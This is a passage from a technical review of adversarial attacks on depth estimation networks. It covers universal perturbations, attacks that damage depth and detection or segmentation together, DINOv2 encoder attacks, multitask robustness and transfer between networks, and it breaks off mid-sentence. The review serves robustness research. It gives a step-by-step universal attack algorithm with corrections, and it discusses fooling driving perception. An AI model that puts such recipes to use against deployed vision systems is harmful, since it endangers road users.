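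Berger and colleagues attacked three convolutional stereo networks with a budget of 0.02, or about 5 on the 0 to 255 scale. They measured the D1 error, which on KITTI is the share of pixels whose disparity is wrong by more than 3 pixels and more than 5 per cent.

| Network | Clean D1 error | With its own perturbations | With AANet's perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | 1.5% | 48.4% | 48.4% |
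| DeepPruner | 1.3% | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| PSMNet | 4.3% | 87.7% | 61.7% |

With a quarter of that budget, the errors were between 8 and 29 per cent, and with a tenth of it the attack had almost no effect. Random noise did little at any budget.

The perturbations also worked on FlyingThings3D, a synthetic dataset of floating objects, against versions of the networks that had not been trained on KITTI. There, a tile made using AANet and KITTI was more effective than a full-size perturbation made the same way, giving AANet an error of 46 per cent compared with 36 per cent.

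At larger budgets, the universal perturbations did more damage than perturbations computed for each image pair with FGSM, which takes only one gradient step.

A second view gives the network evidence that a single image lacks. If a point in the left image has a clear match in the right one, the shift between them gives its depth without any guess about the scene. An attack has to spoil that match to change the depth estimate. Berger and colleagues checked this by comparing the networks' features at truly matching points. The features were closely correlated for clean images, but the correlation weakened layer by layer for attacked ones.

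The damage was greatest where matching is already difficult. The D1 error was 73 per cent for sky and 59 per cent for vegetation, but 17 per cent for cars and 14 per cent for trucks. Berger and colleagues suggest that uniform regions have few distinctive points to match, so the network relies on what it learned about typical scenes. In those regions, a stereo network works much like a monocular one, which has to rely on learned cues everywhere.

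Comparing PSMNet and DeepPruner also suggests that matching offers some protection. The two have the same basic design, but DeepPruner has a module that explicitly matches patches between the views, and its error under attack was 35 points lower.

The attack consistently made the scene look closer. The most common disparity rose from about 2 pixels to about 50 in all three networks. For stereo cameras half a metre apart with a focal length of 700 pixels, that change reduces the estimated depth from 175 metres to 7, which might make a car brake when nothing is close.

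False matches between the two views could explain both the common peak and the damage to uniform regions. If the right-hand tile were a copy of the left-hand one shifted by 50 pixels, the perturbation would be the only texture in a blank sky and would match at a disparity of 50, whatever the scene. Berger and colleagues did not test this explanation. An attacker could not use this mechanism against a monocular network, because it does not compare views.

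### Can a universal perturbation steer depth?

GD-UAP is untargeted, and the targeted attacks by Wong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues work on one image at a time. As of December 2026, no published attack seems to use a single perturbation to make a monocular depth network output a chosen depth map for every image.

The closest evidence comes from semantic segmentation. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) attacked a convolutional network that labels street scenes. They averaged the gradient over the training images, took a step according to its sign and clipped the result. They too could use a repeating tile to limit overfitting.

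Metzen and colleagues tried two kinds of target. A static target is the same label map for every image. The resulting perturbation made the network output nearly the same street whatever the input, and it had local structures that resembled the target street. A dynamic target is the network's own prediction with one category, such as pedestrians, removed. One perturbation removed most pedestrians from the predictions for new images and left the other labels mostly unchanged. Metzen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use static targets against fixed cameras, for example to hide a burglary, and dynamic targets against moving cameras.

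Both have an obvious equivalent for depth. For a static target t, the attacker would minimise

(1/N) Σ L(f(x_n + δ), t)

A dynamic target t would change with the image. For example, t would be 0.9 · f(x_n) to make every scene appear 10 per cent closer.

Depth is probably harder to steer with one perturbation than labels are, because many different network outputs give the same label. Suppose the target at some pixel is "road", and the prediction needs a small shift in one image and a large shift in another. The perturbation can shift both by the large amount, since the first prediction only becomes more confident. Metzen and colleagues made use of this by ignoring any pixel that already had the target label with a confidence above 75 per cent. If the target is instead a depth of 10 metres and the clean predictions are 12 and 40 metres, one image needs a shift of 2 metres and the other a shift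 of 30. A perturbation that shifts both by the same amount must miss the target in at least one image. To succeed in both, it would have to overwhelm the image's own influence on the prediction, or have a different effect on each image.

Rescaling the scene with one fixed pattern faces another difficulty, because Wong and colleagues' perturbations for rescaling acted mostly on the road and along the edges of objects. The road stays in roughly the same place across driving images, but the edges of cars and people change position, so a fixed pattern can't line up with them.

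An attacker may be able to choose the direction of the error even if they can't produce an exact depth map. Berger and colleagues aimed only for a wrong disparity, but the predicted scenes were consistently too close. GD-UAP also appears to have shifted depth mostly in one direction, which depended on the prior.

Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022) set up the targeted universal problem for optical flow, the task of estimating how each pixel moves between two video frames. Like depth, flow is a quantity rather than a label. In *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, they minimise the distance between the predicted flow and a chosen target, and compute both universal perturbations and perturbations for single frame pairs. They note that universal perturbations often have a weaker effect on any one image, and that it is unclear whether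 a given network can output a given target. The same objective would work for depth with almost no change.

A tester who uses the same street depth map as the target for every image should measure how much of the difference between the original prediction and the target the perturbation removes on new images, because most KITTI streets already have similar depth maps.

### Tests on transformers

The evidence on universal perturbations for monocular depth comes almost entirely from convolutional networks published between 2014 and 2019. Belousov et al., Silva et al. and *Test-Time Defense* all computed a separate perturbation for each image in their attacks on DINOv2 depth networks.

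The only recent test that comes close is by Song and colleagues, who included a universal perturbation as a baseline in their August 2026 attack on VGGT. They used the Chamfer distance to measure how far the predicted 3D points moved. The table gives their results for single images from four datasets.

| Attack | COCO | ImageNet | LLFF | CO3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.534 | 0.505 | 0.912 | 0.678 |
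| Universal perturbation | 0.565 | 0.556 | 0.940 | 0.673 |
| Per-image attack, 20 steps | 1.535 | 1.584 | 1.842 | 1.889 |

The universal perturbation was barely better than noise on three datasets and slightly worse on the fourth. On COCO, its gain over noise was about 3 per cent of the per-image attack's gain.

Song and colleagues argue that one fixed pattern fails because it can't adapt to the geometry of different scenes and doesn't account for the relations between views of the same scene. The second reason can't be the main one, because the attack failed even on single images.

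The failure may also have more to do with the baseline than with VGGT. Song and colleagues adapted the baseline from the 2016 work on classifiers, whose algorithm depends on a decision boundary that VGGT does not have, so the result depends heavily on how they adapted it. They were also presenting a rival method and had little reason to tune this one. A stronger test would follow the gradient of the average loss, with and without a repeating tile, and measure depth as well as 3D points.

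Universal attacks can work on transformers in other tasks. *DarkSAM* (2024) presents one against Segment Anything, a transformer-based model that outlines objects in response to a prompt. The attack disrupts object features both in the image itself and in its spatial frequencies. Nobody seems to have tried a similar attack on Depth Anything.

An attacker may not need a universal perturbation if a second network can generate a new perturbation for each frame quickly enough. Song and colleagues' generator took about 20 days to train on one graphics card. It then took 50 to 500 milliseconds per scene, depending on the number of views, while the per-scene attack took 25 to 200 seconds. At its fastest, the generator could just keep up with a camera that records 20 frames per second. Unlike a universal perturbation, which is computed in advance, the generator's perturbation can't be computed until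 the frame arrives.

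## Damaging depth and other tasks with one perturbation

A multi-task attack tries to damage depth estimation and at least one other task with a single perturbation. A driving system usually also detects objects or labels pixels in the same camera image that it uses for depth, and a perturbation computed only for depth may leave those outputs intact. Software could then detect the mismatch, for example when the object detector finds a car where the depth map shows an empty road.

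Universal perturbations are usually weaker than per-image ones. Zhang and colleagues attacked two tasks partly because they expected the second task to make their universal perturbation more damaging to depth estimation.

### The universal attack, step by step

The algorithm uses a depth network and PSPNet, a separate semantic segmentation network. Zhang and colleagues trained PSPNet on Cityscapes, a dataset of labelled street scenes, and computed the perturbation on KITTI. KITTI has measured depth but no large set of segmentation labels, so the attack can't push PSPNet's predictions away from the correct labels. It pushes the prediction for each pixel towards the category to which PSPNet gives the lowest probability. If PSPNet gives a pixel a probability of 0.90 for road, 0.09 for pavement and 0.01 for sky, the target is sky.

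The steps are:

1. Fill the universal perturbation δ with random values.
2. Take a minibatch, which is a small group of training images, and set the running gradient g to zero.
3. Compute the average depth loss and the average segmentation loss over the minibatch, and the gradient of each with respect to the pixel values.
4. Divide each gradient by the sum of its absolute values and combine the two: ḡ = w_depth · ∇L_depth / ‖∇L_depth‖₁ + w_seg · ∇L_seg / ‖∇L_seg‖₁
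5. Replace g with μ · g + ḡ, as in the momentum method for single images.
6. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of the sign of g, and clip it to within ε of the original.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until T steps are complete.
8. Subtract the original images from the attacked ones and average the differences over the minibatch. Call the result δ_B.
9. Add γ · δ_B to δ, where γ is a learning rate.
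10. Repeat steps 2 to 9 for the other minibatches, going through the training set as many times as required.

Zhang and colleagues made two passes through 17,913 training images. They kept the budget of 16 and the other settings from their per-image attacks. They weighted depth and segmentation at 0.5 each for the two-task attack, and at 1 and 0 for the depth-only version.

The division in step 4 keeps one task from dominating the other. Suppose that for two pixel values, the direction that harms depth is (6, −2) and the direction that harms segmentation is (0.01, 0.03). Their plain sum is (6.01, −1.97), so segmentation has no influence on the signs. After division, the two directions are (0.75, −0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), and their average is (0.5, 0.25), so the second pixel value increases instead of decreasing.

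### What the printed algorithm leaves open

The formula in step 4 needs a minus sign before the segmentation gradient. The attack should raise the depth loss but lower the segmentation loss, which measures the distance from the least likely label. As printed, step 4 adds the two gradients, and step 6 then pushes both losses up. On a road pixel whose least likely label is "sky", this would make "sky" even less likely, which would hardly disturb the segmentation. The original code probably had the minus sign, since an example picture shows a badly distorted segmentation, but the paper doesn't confirm it.

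It is also unclear how the algorithm keeps δ within the budget. Step 6 keeps each attacked image within 16 of the original, so no entry of δ_B can exceed 16. But step 9 adds one δ_B after another without clipping the total, and with ten images per minibatch, two passes would add about 3,600 of them. The paper gives neither the minibatch size nor γ. Its definition of a universal attack includes the budget, so the code presumably clipped δ somewhere. Clipping after every minibatch is the safest choice, though it may not give the same perturbation as clipping once at the end.

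A less obvious problem is that step 2 starts from clean images. Universal attacks usually add the current δ before computing a gradient, so that each update can correct for the cases where δ fails. Here δ is in effect an average of perturbations made for individual images, which partly cancel each other out. If a pixel value rises by 16 in 60 per cent of the images and falls by 16 in the rest, the average change is only 3.2. Starting each minibatch from x + δ would probably make the attack stronger, but the results would no longer be comparable with the published ones.

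### Adding segmentation helped in some cases and hurt in others

The table gives the RMSE in metres for three of the four depth networks that Zhang and colleagues had attacked one image at a time. The last row repeats the result of the per-image attack with momentum, which used the same validation set and budget.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.22 | 4.42 | 4.17 |
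| Universal FGSM, depth only | 5.97 | 6.78 | 6.18 |
| Universal FGSM, depth and segmentation | 6.69 | 8.10 | 8.20 |
| Universal I-FGSM, depth only | 6.11 | 6.88 | 6.46 |
| Universal I-FGSM, depth and segmentation | 5.57 | 6.02 | 5.86 |
| Universal MI-FGSM, depth only | 7.17 | 7.50 | 7.26 |
| Universal MI-FGSM, depth and segmentation | 9.38 | 8.58 | 9.76 |
| Per-image MI-FGSM, depth only | 32.37 | 36.23 | 38.37 |

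Adding segmentation raised the depth error by 0.7 to 2.0 metres with FGSM and by 1.1 to 2.5 metres with momentum. With plain iteration, it lowered the error on all three networks by 0.5 to 0.9 metres.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that segmentation adds high-level information about the scene to the low-level signal from depth. They mention the improvement with FGSM and with momentum but do not discuss the decline with I-FGSM. If the extra information explained the improvement, it should also have helped I-FGSM, which uses the same two losses with the same weights.

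The benefit of adding a second task is surprising, because an attack that only has to damage depth could always choose the same perturbation as the two-task attack. On the training images, the best depth-only perturbation must therefore do at least as much damage to depth. If the two-task attack did better, either the depth-only search missed stronger perturbations, or the two-task perturbation worked better on new images, or it was larger. The missing clipping step makes a larger perturbation hard to rule out, and reporting the average size of each δ would show whether it was. Replacing PSPNet with a second depth network would test whether the benefit depends on semantics.

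The results also contain no segmentation score. The evidence that one perturbation damages both tasks is a single example picture.

The strongest universal perturbations added 4 to 6 metres of error, only 13 to 18 per cent of what the per-image attack added. Even a single step of FGSM on each image did more damage, with errors of about 11.5 metres. Taking 20 steps instead of one at least tripled the error in the per-image tests on these networks, but raised the depth-only universal error by just 0.1 to 0.3 metres. This fits the averaging problem, since later steps mostly adapt a perturbation to its own image and averaging removes those details. GD-UAP, which does not use a depth loss, added about as much error as the strongest universal perturbations with a budget of only 10, though on a different network, Monodepth.

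### One generator with an output for each task

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Task Adversarial Attack*, trained a network to produce the perturbations, with one encoder shared by all tasks and a separate decoder for each. The attacker feeds in the image to be attacked, or a fixed random pattern to get a universal perturbation. Each decoder's output, scaled to fit the size limit, is the perturbation for its task.

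The generator learns by minimising the average of −log L_t over the tasks, where L_t is the target network's loss on task t. Because of the logarithm, only relative changes in a loss matter. Raising one task's loss from 10 to 11 lowers this average by the same amount as raising another's from 0.1 to 0.11, so a task with large loss values can't dominate the training.

The target was a convolutional network trained on NYU Depth V2 to segment images into 13 categories and predict depth and surface normals (the directions surfaces face). The perturbation budget was 5, presumably on the 0 to 255 scale. The table compares the shared generator with a separate generator for each task. The segmentation score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the categories.

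| Perturbation | Generator | Segmentation mIoU | Depth relative error | Mean error of normals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 18.6% | 0.250 | 33.0° |
| Universal | Separate | 5.2% | 0.552 | 69.5° |
| Universal | Shared | 5.1% | 0.557 | 68.6° |
| Per image | Separate | 1.3% | 0.626 | 69.2° |
| Per image | Shared | 1.3% | 0.605 | 69.7° |

Sharing the encoder had little effect on the damage, though it made per-image attacks on depth slightly weaker. Its main benefit was efficiency. For per-image attacks, it cut the generator from 3.8 to 1.3 million parameters and the time to produce all three perturbations from 342 to 126 milliseconds. Speed hardly matters for universal perturbations, which the attacker computes once in advance.

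This attack uses a separate perturbation for each task, so despite its name it is not a multi-task attack in the sense used here. An attacker can apply only one of the perturbations to a camera image at full strength. Guo and colleagues don't report how much the depth perturbation damages segmentation or normals, although they could have measured this easily because one network produces all three outputs.

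Their universal perturbations more than doubled the relative depth error and added almost 90 per cent as much absolute error as the per-image ones. Zhang and colleagues found a much larger gap between the two kinds, probably in part because they optimised each per-image perturbation over 20 steps, whereas a generator produces one in a single pass. The target network was also not very accurate to begin with.

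### Hiding a car while shifting its depth

*BiTAA*, the 2025 attack that edits a 3D model of an object instead of pixel values, uses one set of changes to attack both object detection and depth estimation. The 3D model consists of many small coloured blobs, each described by 14 numbers for its position, size, rotation, opacity and colour. Zhang, Zhou and Yin render the object from several viewpoints, give the pictures to an object detector and a depth network, and adjust the blobs to lower the sum of two main losses.

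The detection loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the detector's highest confidence in any vehicle. It is 2.3 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.1 at a confidence of 0.1, so it penalises high confidence most. The depth loss rewards a chosen shift in predicted depth, nearer or farther, inside the detector's box around the car. Further terms limit changes to the object's shape and colours. A tester should take the box from the clean picture, because a successful attack removes the detector's box and the depth loss skips any view without one.

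The tests covered three detectors and three depth networks. Detection accuracy, measured as mean average precision, fell from 74.7 to 15.0 per cent. (The paper's text also gives 6.05 per cent, but its tables consistently show about 15.) The best of five earlier attacks on detectors lowered accuracy to 28.2 per cent. Relative depth error under the new attack was 0.199, slightly above the 0.195 from the best of three earlier attacks on depth.

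BiTAA beat specialised attacks on both of its target tasks. This is weak evidence that combining tasks helps, because BiTAA can also change an object's shape, while the rival methods mostly alter its surface or add a patch.

Zhang, Zhou and Yin also ran the attack with one loss at a time and measured the effect on the other task. Attacks computed for detection raised the relative depth error by 17.1 per cent on average. Those computed for depth lowered detection accuracy by 5.6 per cent. Results varied widely between pairs of networks. An attack on the detector Mask R-CNN raised Depth Anything's error by 34 per cent, while one on Monodepth2 lowered Faster R-CNN's accuracy by less than 1 per cent.

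They conclude that damage spreads more readily from detection to depth than from depth to detection. But the detection loss pushes confidence towards zero, while the depth loss stops once the shift reaches its target of about 10 per cent at most. The depth-only attack may have affected detection less because its target was so limited. An attack that pushed depth as far as possible would be a fairer comparison.

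The depth target may also explain why the joint attack raised the depth error by only about 6 per cent in the main comparison, a third of the increase from the detection-only attacks. A loss that holds the depth near a chosen value is therefore poorly suited to causing large depth errors.

### Attacking only the shared encoder

Many current systems use one pretrained encoder, such as DINOv2, and add a small part called a head for each task. If an attack corrupts the encoder's features, every head receives bad input. The attacker needs the encoder's weights, which are often public, but doesn't need to know what the heads do. Both attacks below work across tasks, but they are not universal because they compute a new perturbation for each image.

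Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, compare the features of the attacked image with those of the clean one by cosine similarity. This is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the encoder on a set of training images and compute the mean features.
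2. Subtract this mean from the clean image's features.
3. Do the same for the attacked image's features, and compute the cosine similarity between the two.
4. Change the pixels to lower the similarity, stay within the budget, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until 50 steps are complete.

Subtracting the mean matters when all features share a large common part. The features (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though the part that varies between images has the opposite sign. If the mean is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. In practice, subtraction made the attack only slightly stronger. For a DINOv2 encoder, classification accuracy under attack was 0.2 per cent with subtraction and 0.4 per cent without.

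The next table gives results for the smallest DINOv2 at a typical change of about 2.5 levels per pixel value. The encoder attack shown targets the features of the image patches.

| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| On the classification head | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| On the segmentation head | 40.6% | 9.2% |
| On the encoder's patch features | 0.1% | 11.6% |

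The encoder attack was nearly as damaging on each task as the attack designed for that task. The encoder attack worked best when it targeted the final layer. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked the fifth of the 12 layers instead, accuracy stayed at 73 per cent and mIoU at 50 per cent.

They did not test depth, but Silva and colleagues did, using an attention loss and a feature loss. For the attention loss, they multiply each attention weight on the attacked image by the corresponding weight on the clean image and minimise the sum of the products. The feature loss is the distance between the features of the clean and attacked images.

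Their printed equations have a sign problem like Zhang and colleagues', because they also minimise the feature distance. That distance is zero before the attack, so minimising it would change nothing. The feature loss alone did a lot of damage, so the code must have maximised the distance.

The attack ran for 250 steps with a budget of 8. Its depth results are for NYU Depth V2 and its segmentation results are for ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the small DINOv2 model and the second is for the base model.

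| Attack | Depth RMSE | Share of the direct attack's added depth error | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 m, 0.46 m | 0% | 0.420, 0.450 |
| Directly on the task's output | 2.60 m, 2.74 m | 100% | 0.010, 0.010 |
| Attention | 1.50 m, 1.35 m | 48%, 39% | 0.008, 0.010 |
| Features | 1.44 m, 1.07 m | 45%, 27% | 0.026, 0.044 |
| Attention and features | 1.46 m, 1.34 m | 46%, 39% | 0.008, 0.009 |

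The attention attack matched the direct attack on segmentation. On depth, it added less than half as much error as the direct attack but still tripled the RMSE. Silva and colleagues explain that attention mattered more than features for depth because depth estimation depends on spatial relations between pixels, which attention captures.

The gap between the two tasks may come partly from how they are scored. A segmentation score can't fall below zero, so two attacks that both ruin segmentation look equally strong, even if one corrupts the features far more. Depth error can grow much further. Belousov and colleagues' direct attack did far more damage with a smaller budget, so a stronger direct attack might make the encoder attacks on depth look even weaker.

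An encoder attack's perturbation doesn't depend on the task heads, so the same perturbation should damage both depth and segmentation. But Silva and colleagues tested the two tasks on different datasets, so no image has scores for both. Their depth heads also use only the encoder's last layer. A decoder that uses features from several layers, as DPT's does, might be more robust, since attacks on the middle layers did much less damage.

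The attack also requires the target's encoder to be close to the public one. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the public DINOv2 and tested the resulting images on versions they had fine-tuned for classification. Accuracy was only 10 per cent when fine-tuning adjusted a small set of added weights, but 92 per cent when it adjusted the whole network. Depth Anything also uses a fine-tuned DINOv2 encoder, so perturbations computed on the public version might affect it much less.

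### Does training for several tasks make a network harder to attack?

If one perturbation has to damage several tasks, it may do less harm to each. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, turned this idea into a theorem about networks with a shared encoder. For small perturbations, the most an attacker can raise a loss is proportional to the size of its gradient. With M tasks, the joint loss is the average of the task losses, so its gradient is the average of the task gradients, and these partly cancel. If the gradients have zero mean and the same typical size, the network's vulnerability is proportional to

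√( (1 + (2/M) · Σ ρ_ij) / M )

where ρ_ij is the correlation between the gradients of tasks i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs. For two unrelated tasks, this is √(1/2), or 71 per cent of the vulnerability with one task. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 87 per cent, and with identical tasks there is no gain.

The theorem guarantees less than it seems to, because one perturbation can still damage two tasks fairly effectively. When the two gradients are equally large and at right angles, the best joint perturbation raises each loss by 71 per cent of what a dedicated attack could achieve, so the total damage is 1.41 times that from attacking one task. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who targets only depth.

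Mao and colleagues tested that case on Cityscapes. They trained a convolutional network for depth alone, then for depth with segmentation, image reconstruction or both, and attacked only the depth output with a perturbation budget of 4. The table gives the absolute depth error.

| Training tasks | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Momentum, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1.80 | 3.16 | 6.96 | 10.80 | 12.04 |
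| Depth, segmentation | 1.79 | 3.01 | 6.15 | 9.69 | 10.72 |
| Depth, reconstruction | 1.82 | 3.00 | 6.03 | 9.74 | 10.97 |
| All three | 1.80 | 3.24 | 6.59 | 10.41 | 11.69 |

Adding segmentation lowered the error under the strongest attack by 11 per cent, but the error was still six times the clean error. Training on all three tasks helped less than training on two, so robustness can't depend only on the number of tasks. The error differed far more between 10 and 100 steps of PGD than between any two networks.

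The gains were bigger on Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes with labels for many tasks. Mao and colleagues trained 110 networks, each with one main task and one auxiliary task, and attacked the main task. In 90 of them, the main task did better under attack than in a network trained for it alone. The average improvement over all 110 was about 10 per cent. The two depth tasks improved most, by about 23 per cent. One measures distance along the camera's viewing axis, the other straight-line distance from the camera. For depth along the axis, adding segmentation as the auxiliary task reduced the error under attack by 59 per cent, but adding shading prediction increased it by 8 per cent.

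In *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation*, Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt (2020) trained a network to segment images and to estimate depth from unlabelled video, then removed the depth decoder. The remaining network withstood noise and attacks better than one trained only on segmentation. This result supports adding depth estimation as an auxiliary task but provides no evidence about attacks on depth estimation.

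In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, Ghamizi and colleagues repeated the Taskonomy experiments with 935 combinations of tasks and found no reliable gain in robustness. Their results agreed with the theorem when they limited the overall size of the perturbation, as its proof does, but not when they limited the change to each pixel value. With two larger encoders, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, 80 per cent of the multi-task networks were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than networks trained for that task alone.

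They argue that the vulnerability of each added task matters more than the number of tasks. Suppose one task has a gradient of size 1, and the attacker adds a second task to the joint loss with a gradient of size 5, at right angles to the first. The average gradient has a size of √(1 + 25) / 2, or about 2.5, so the joint loss is easier to raise than the first task's loss alone. Mao and colleagues had already found that the joint gradient generally shrank as they added tasks but grew when they added depth, which they attributed to the wide range of depth values.

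The rebuttal's strongest point is that weak attacks can make a network look robust. Ghamizi and colleagues trained networks with task weights tuned to stop any one task from dominating, and these networks looked far more robust against 25 steps of PGD. Most of this apparent robustness vanished under Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. The table gives their results for depth along the viewing axis. Each number is the increase in error divided by the clean error, so 5.61 means the error under attack was 6.61 times the clean error.

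| Auxiliary task | PGD, equal weights | PGD, tuned weights | Auto-PGD, equal weights | Auto-PGD, tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.61 | Not given | 23.88 | 23.19 |
| Segmentation | 5.74 | 1.25 | 17.17 | 18.27 |
| Straight-line depth | 5.28 | 2.00 | 13.50 | 13.08 |
| Surface normals | 6.88 | 1.65 | 24.10 | 15.92 |
| Occlusion edges | 6.41 | 1.92 | 24.98 | 23.90 |

For a network trained on depth and segmentation with tuned weights, the increase was 1.25 under PGD and 18.27 under Auto-PGD. The network had looked robust to PGD only because the attack was weak. Ghamizi and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, in which effective perturbations still exist but the network's gradients are a poor guide to finding them.

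They also designed an attack on several tasks at once that gives more weight to tasks whose losses are rising more slowly. This weighting would be a natural replacement for the fixed weights of 0.5 in the algorithm by Zhang and colleagues.

For depth, though, the Auto-PGD columns partly support Mao and colleagues. Adding segmentation with equal weights reduced the increase in error by 28 per cent, and adding the other depth task reduced it by 43 per cent. Surface normals and occlusion edges raised it slightly. If Auto-PGD attacked both tasks at once, some of the reduction only reflects the attack being divided between them. If it attacked depth alone, the right auxiliary task seems to protect depth somewhat, but not nearly enough to make the network safe.

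The two groups also measure robustness differently, which may explain some of their disagreement. Mao and colleagues compare errors under attack, while Ghamizi and colleagues divide the increase in error by the clean error. Suppose a network trained only for depth has an error of 1 metre on clean images and 6 metres under attack. Training with an added task lowers these to 0.8 and 5.6 metres. The multitask network is more accurate in both conditions, but it counts as more vulnerable on the relative measure because its error increases by 6 times the clean error instead of 5. A tester should report both errors in metres, under an attack on depth alone and under an attack on all the tasks, and should keep adding attack steps until the error stops rising.

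## Testing whether a perturbation works on other models

Most of the strongest attacks described so far use the attacked network's gradients, which attackers often can't access. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *BadPart* that the networks in self-driving cars are typically closed-source. Without gradients, an attacker has to query the network or rely on transfer, where a perturbation computed on another network, called the source, also affects the one under attack.

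### Reading a transfer table

Zhang and colleagues tested every pairing of their four KITTI networks. The table gives the RMSE in metres for their untargeted momentum attack with a budget of 16. Each row is the network on which they computed the perturbation, and each column is the network they attacked with it. Brackets mark the white-box results, where both networks are the same.

| Computed on | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
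|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4.22 | 4.42 | 4.17 | 4.70 |
| ResNet-18 | (32.37) | 11.60 | 16.70 | 9.63 |
| VGG-16 | 9.00 | (36.23) | 12.52 | 8.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 10.51 | 10.40 | (38.37) | 8.54 |
| ResNet-101 | 9.08 | 9.00 | 11.66 | (24.52) |

Only the twelve numbers without brackets measure transfer, and the baseline for each is the clean error at the top of its column. The best transfer result was from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, where the perturbation raised the error from 4.17 to 16.70 metres, four times the clean error. The weakest was from VGG-16 to ResNet-101, where the error rose to 1.8 times the clean error. On average, the transferred perturbations added about 22 per cent as much error as the white-box ones.

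The four networks had the same decoder design and training data, which favoured transfer. An outside attacker's model might share neither with the target. Perturbations did not always transfer better between similar encoders, though. Those made for VGG-16 did more damage to ResNet-50 than those made for ResNet-101 did.

Plain iteration, the strongest white-box attack, easily beat a single step on the source network, but on the other networks the single step did better in nine of the twelve pairings, causing an average error of 9.7 metres against 8.8. The later steps probably fit the perturbation to details of the source that other networks don't share. Momentum beat plain iteration in all twelve pairings and averaged 10.6 metres, but the single step was still the most effective attack on ResNet-101 from every source.

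### Why steering transfers worse than spoiling

The next table has the same layout but shows the targeted attack, which was designed to change the predicted depth of objects to 100 metres. The numbers are the mean predicted depth of the objects, in metres.

| Computed on | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20.76 | 20.57 | 20.82 | 21.34 |
| ResNet-18 | (72.35) | 27.38 | 35.54 | 25.57 |
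| VGG-16 | 24.08 | (76.47) | 27.07 | 22.76 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.34 | 25.21 | (79.78) | 23.96 |
| ResNet-101 | 24.34 | 23.65 | 26.89 | (56.65) |

On average, the white-box attacks closed 64 per cent of the gap to 100 metres, while the transferred attacks closed about 6 per cent. Eleven of the twelve transferred results were between 22.8 and 27.4 metres. The best, again from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, reached 35.5 metres, which closed less than a fifth of the gap. With a single attack step, the objects appeared slightly closer instead of farther away in eight of the twelve pairings.

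So it is fair to say that the untargeted attacks work on unseen networks, but not that the targeted ones do. Zhang and colleagues' claim that they can make an object at 20 metres appear to be at 80 metres applies only to attackers who have the network's weights.

A perturbation can raise an unseen network's error without moving its prediction closer to the attacker's target. Suppose a perturbation is meant to push four points on a car 10 metres farther away, but on an unseen network it moves them by +10, −10, +10 and −10 metres. If the network was accurate before, its RMSE over these points is now 10 metres, the same as if the attack had succeeded, yet the car's mean predicted depth has not changed. Almost any large change in the prediction adds error, but only a change in the right direction, at the right pixels, brings the prediction closer to a target. A targeted attack also has to keep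 the predicted depth of the rest of the scene unchanged, and that balance depends on the source network's exact weights.

Even the shifts of a few metres are weak evidence that steering transfers, because damaged depth maps may tend to place nearby objects farther away whatever the target. A tester could check this by computing a second perturbation with a target of 5 metres. If steering transfers, the same objects should appear closer in the unseen network's depth map.

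### Transfer among Monodepth, Monodepth2 and PackNet

Wong and colleagues tested transfer with a more modest aim, making the whole scene appear 5 or 10 per cent closer or farther. Monodepth and Monodepth2 have similar designs and training losses, although Monodepth has a ResNet-50 encoder and Monodepth2 a ResNet-18. PackNet is less closely related, since it uses 3D convolutions and a different loss, and its training also uses the camera car's speed to get metric depth.

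Perturbations did not transfer between PackNet and either Monodepth or Monodepth2, in either direction. Some transferred between Monodepth and Monodepth2 at the smallest budget, 0.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, but transfer fell as the budget rose to 5.1.

This seems odd, since a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. Wong and colleagues suggest that the larger perturbations overfit to the source network. The results of Zhang and colleagues fit that explanation, since extra steps strengthened the attack on the source network but often weakened it on others. But for Monodepth2, the learning rate was also 50 times higher at the largest budget than at the smallest, which may have led to a different kind of perturbation. Computing a perturbation at the smallest budget and multiplying it by ten would help separate the two possible causes.

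Wong and colleagues found that their perturbations did not steer other models' predictions toward the attacker's target, which agrees with most of the targeted results above. They concluded that these attacks pose no practical danger for now, because they do not transfer and take about 12 seconds per image. The claim about transfer is too broad, because their test measured only how close the prediction came to the target. A perturbation that badly damaged the depth map in some other way would have counted as a failure.

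### One perturbation for two networks

An attacker who is unsure which of two networks a system uses could try to attack both at once. Wong and colleagues did this in two ways for Monodepth and Monodepth2.

The simple way to attack both networks with one perturbation was to add together the perturbations computed separately for each. At the smallest budget, the sum affected each network almost as strongly as that network's own perturbation, but it became less effective as the budget grew. This comparison may overstate the sum's effectiveness, because the paper does not mention clipping the sum to the budget. Two changes of 0.5 can add up to 1, so the sum may have had up to twice the budget of a single perturbation.

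The better way was to optimise one perturbation on both networks from the start:

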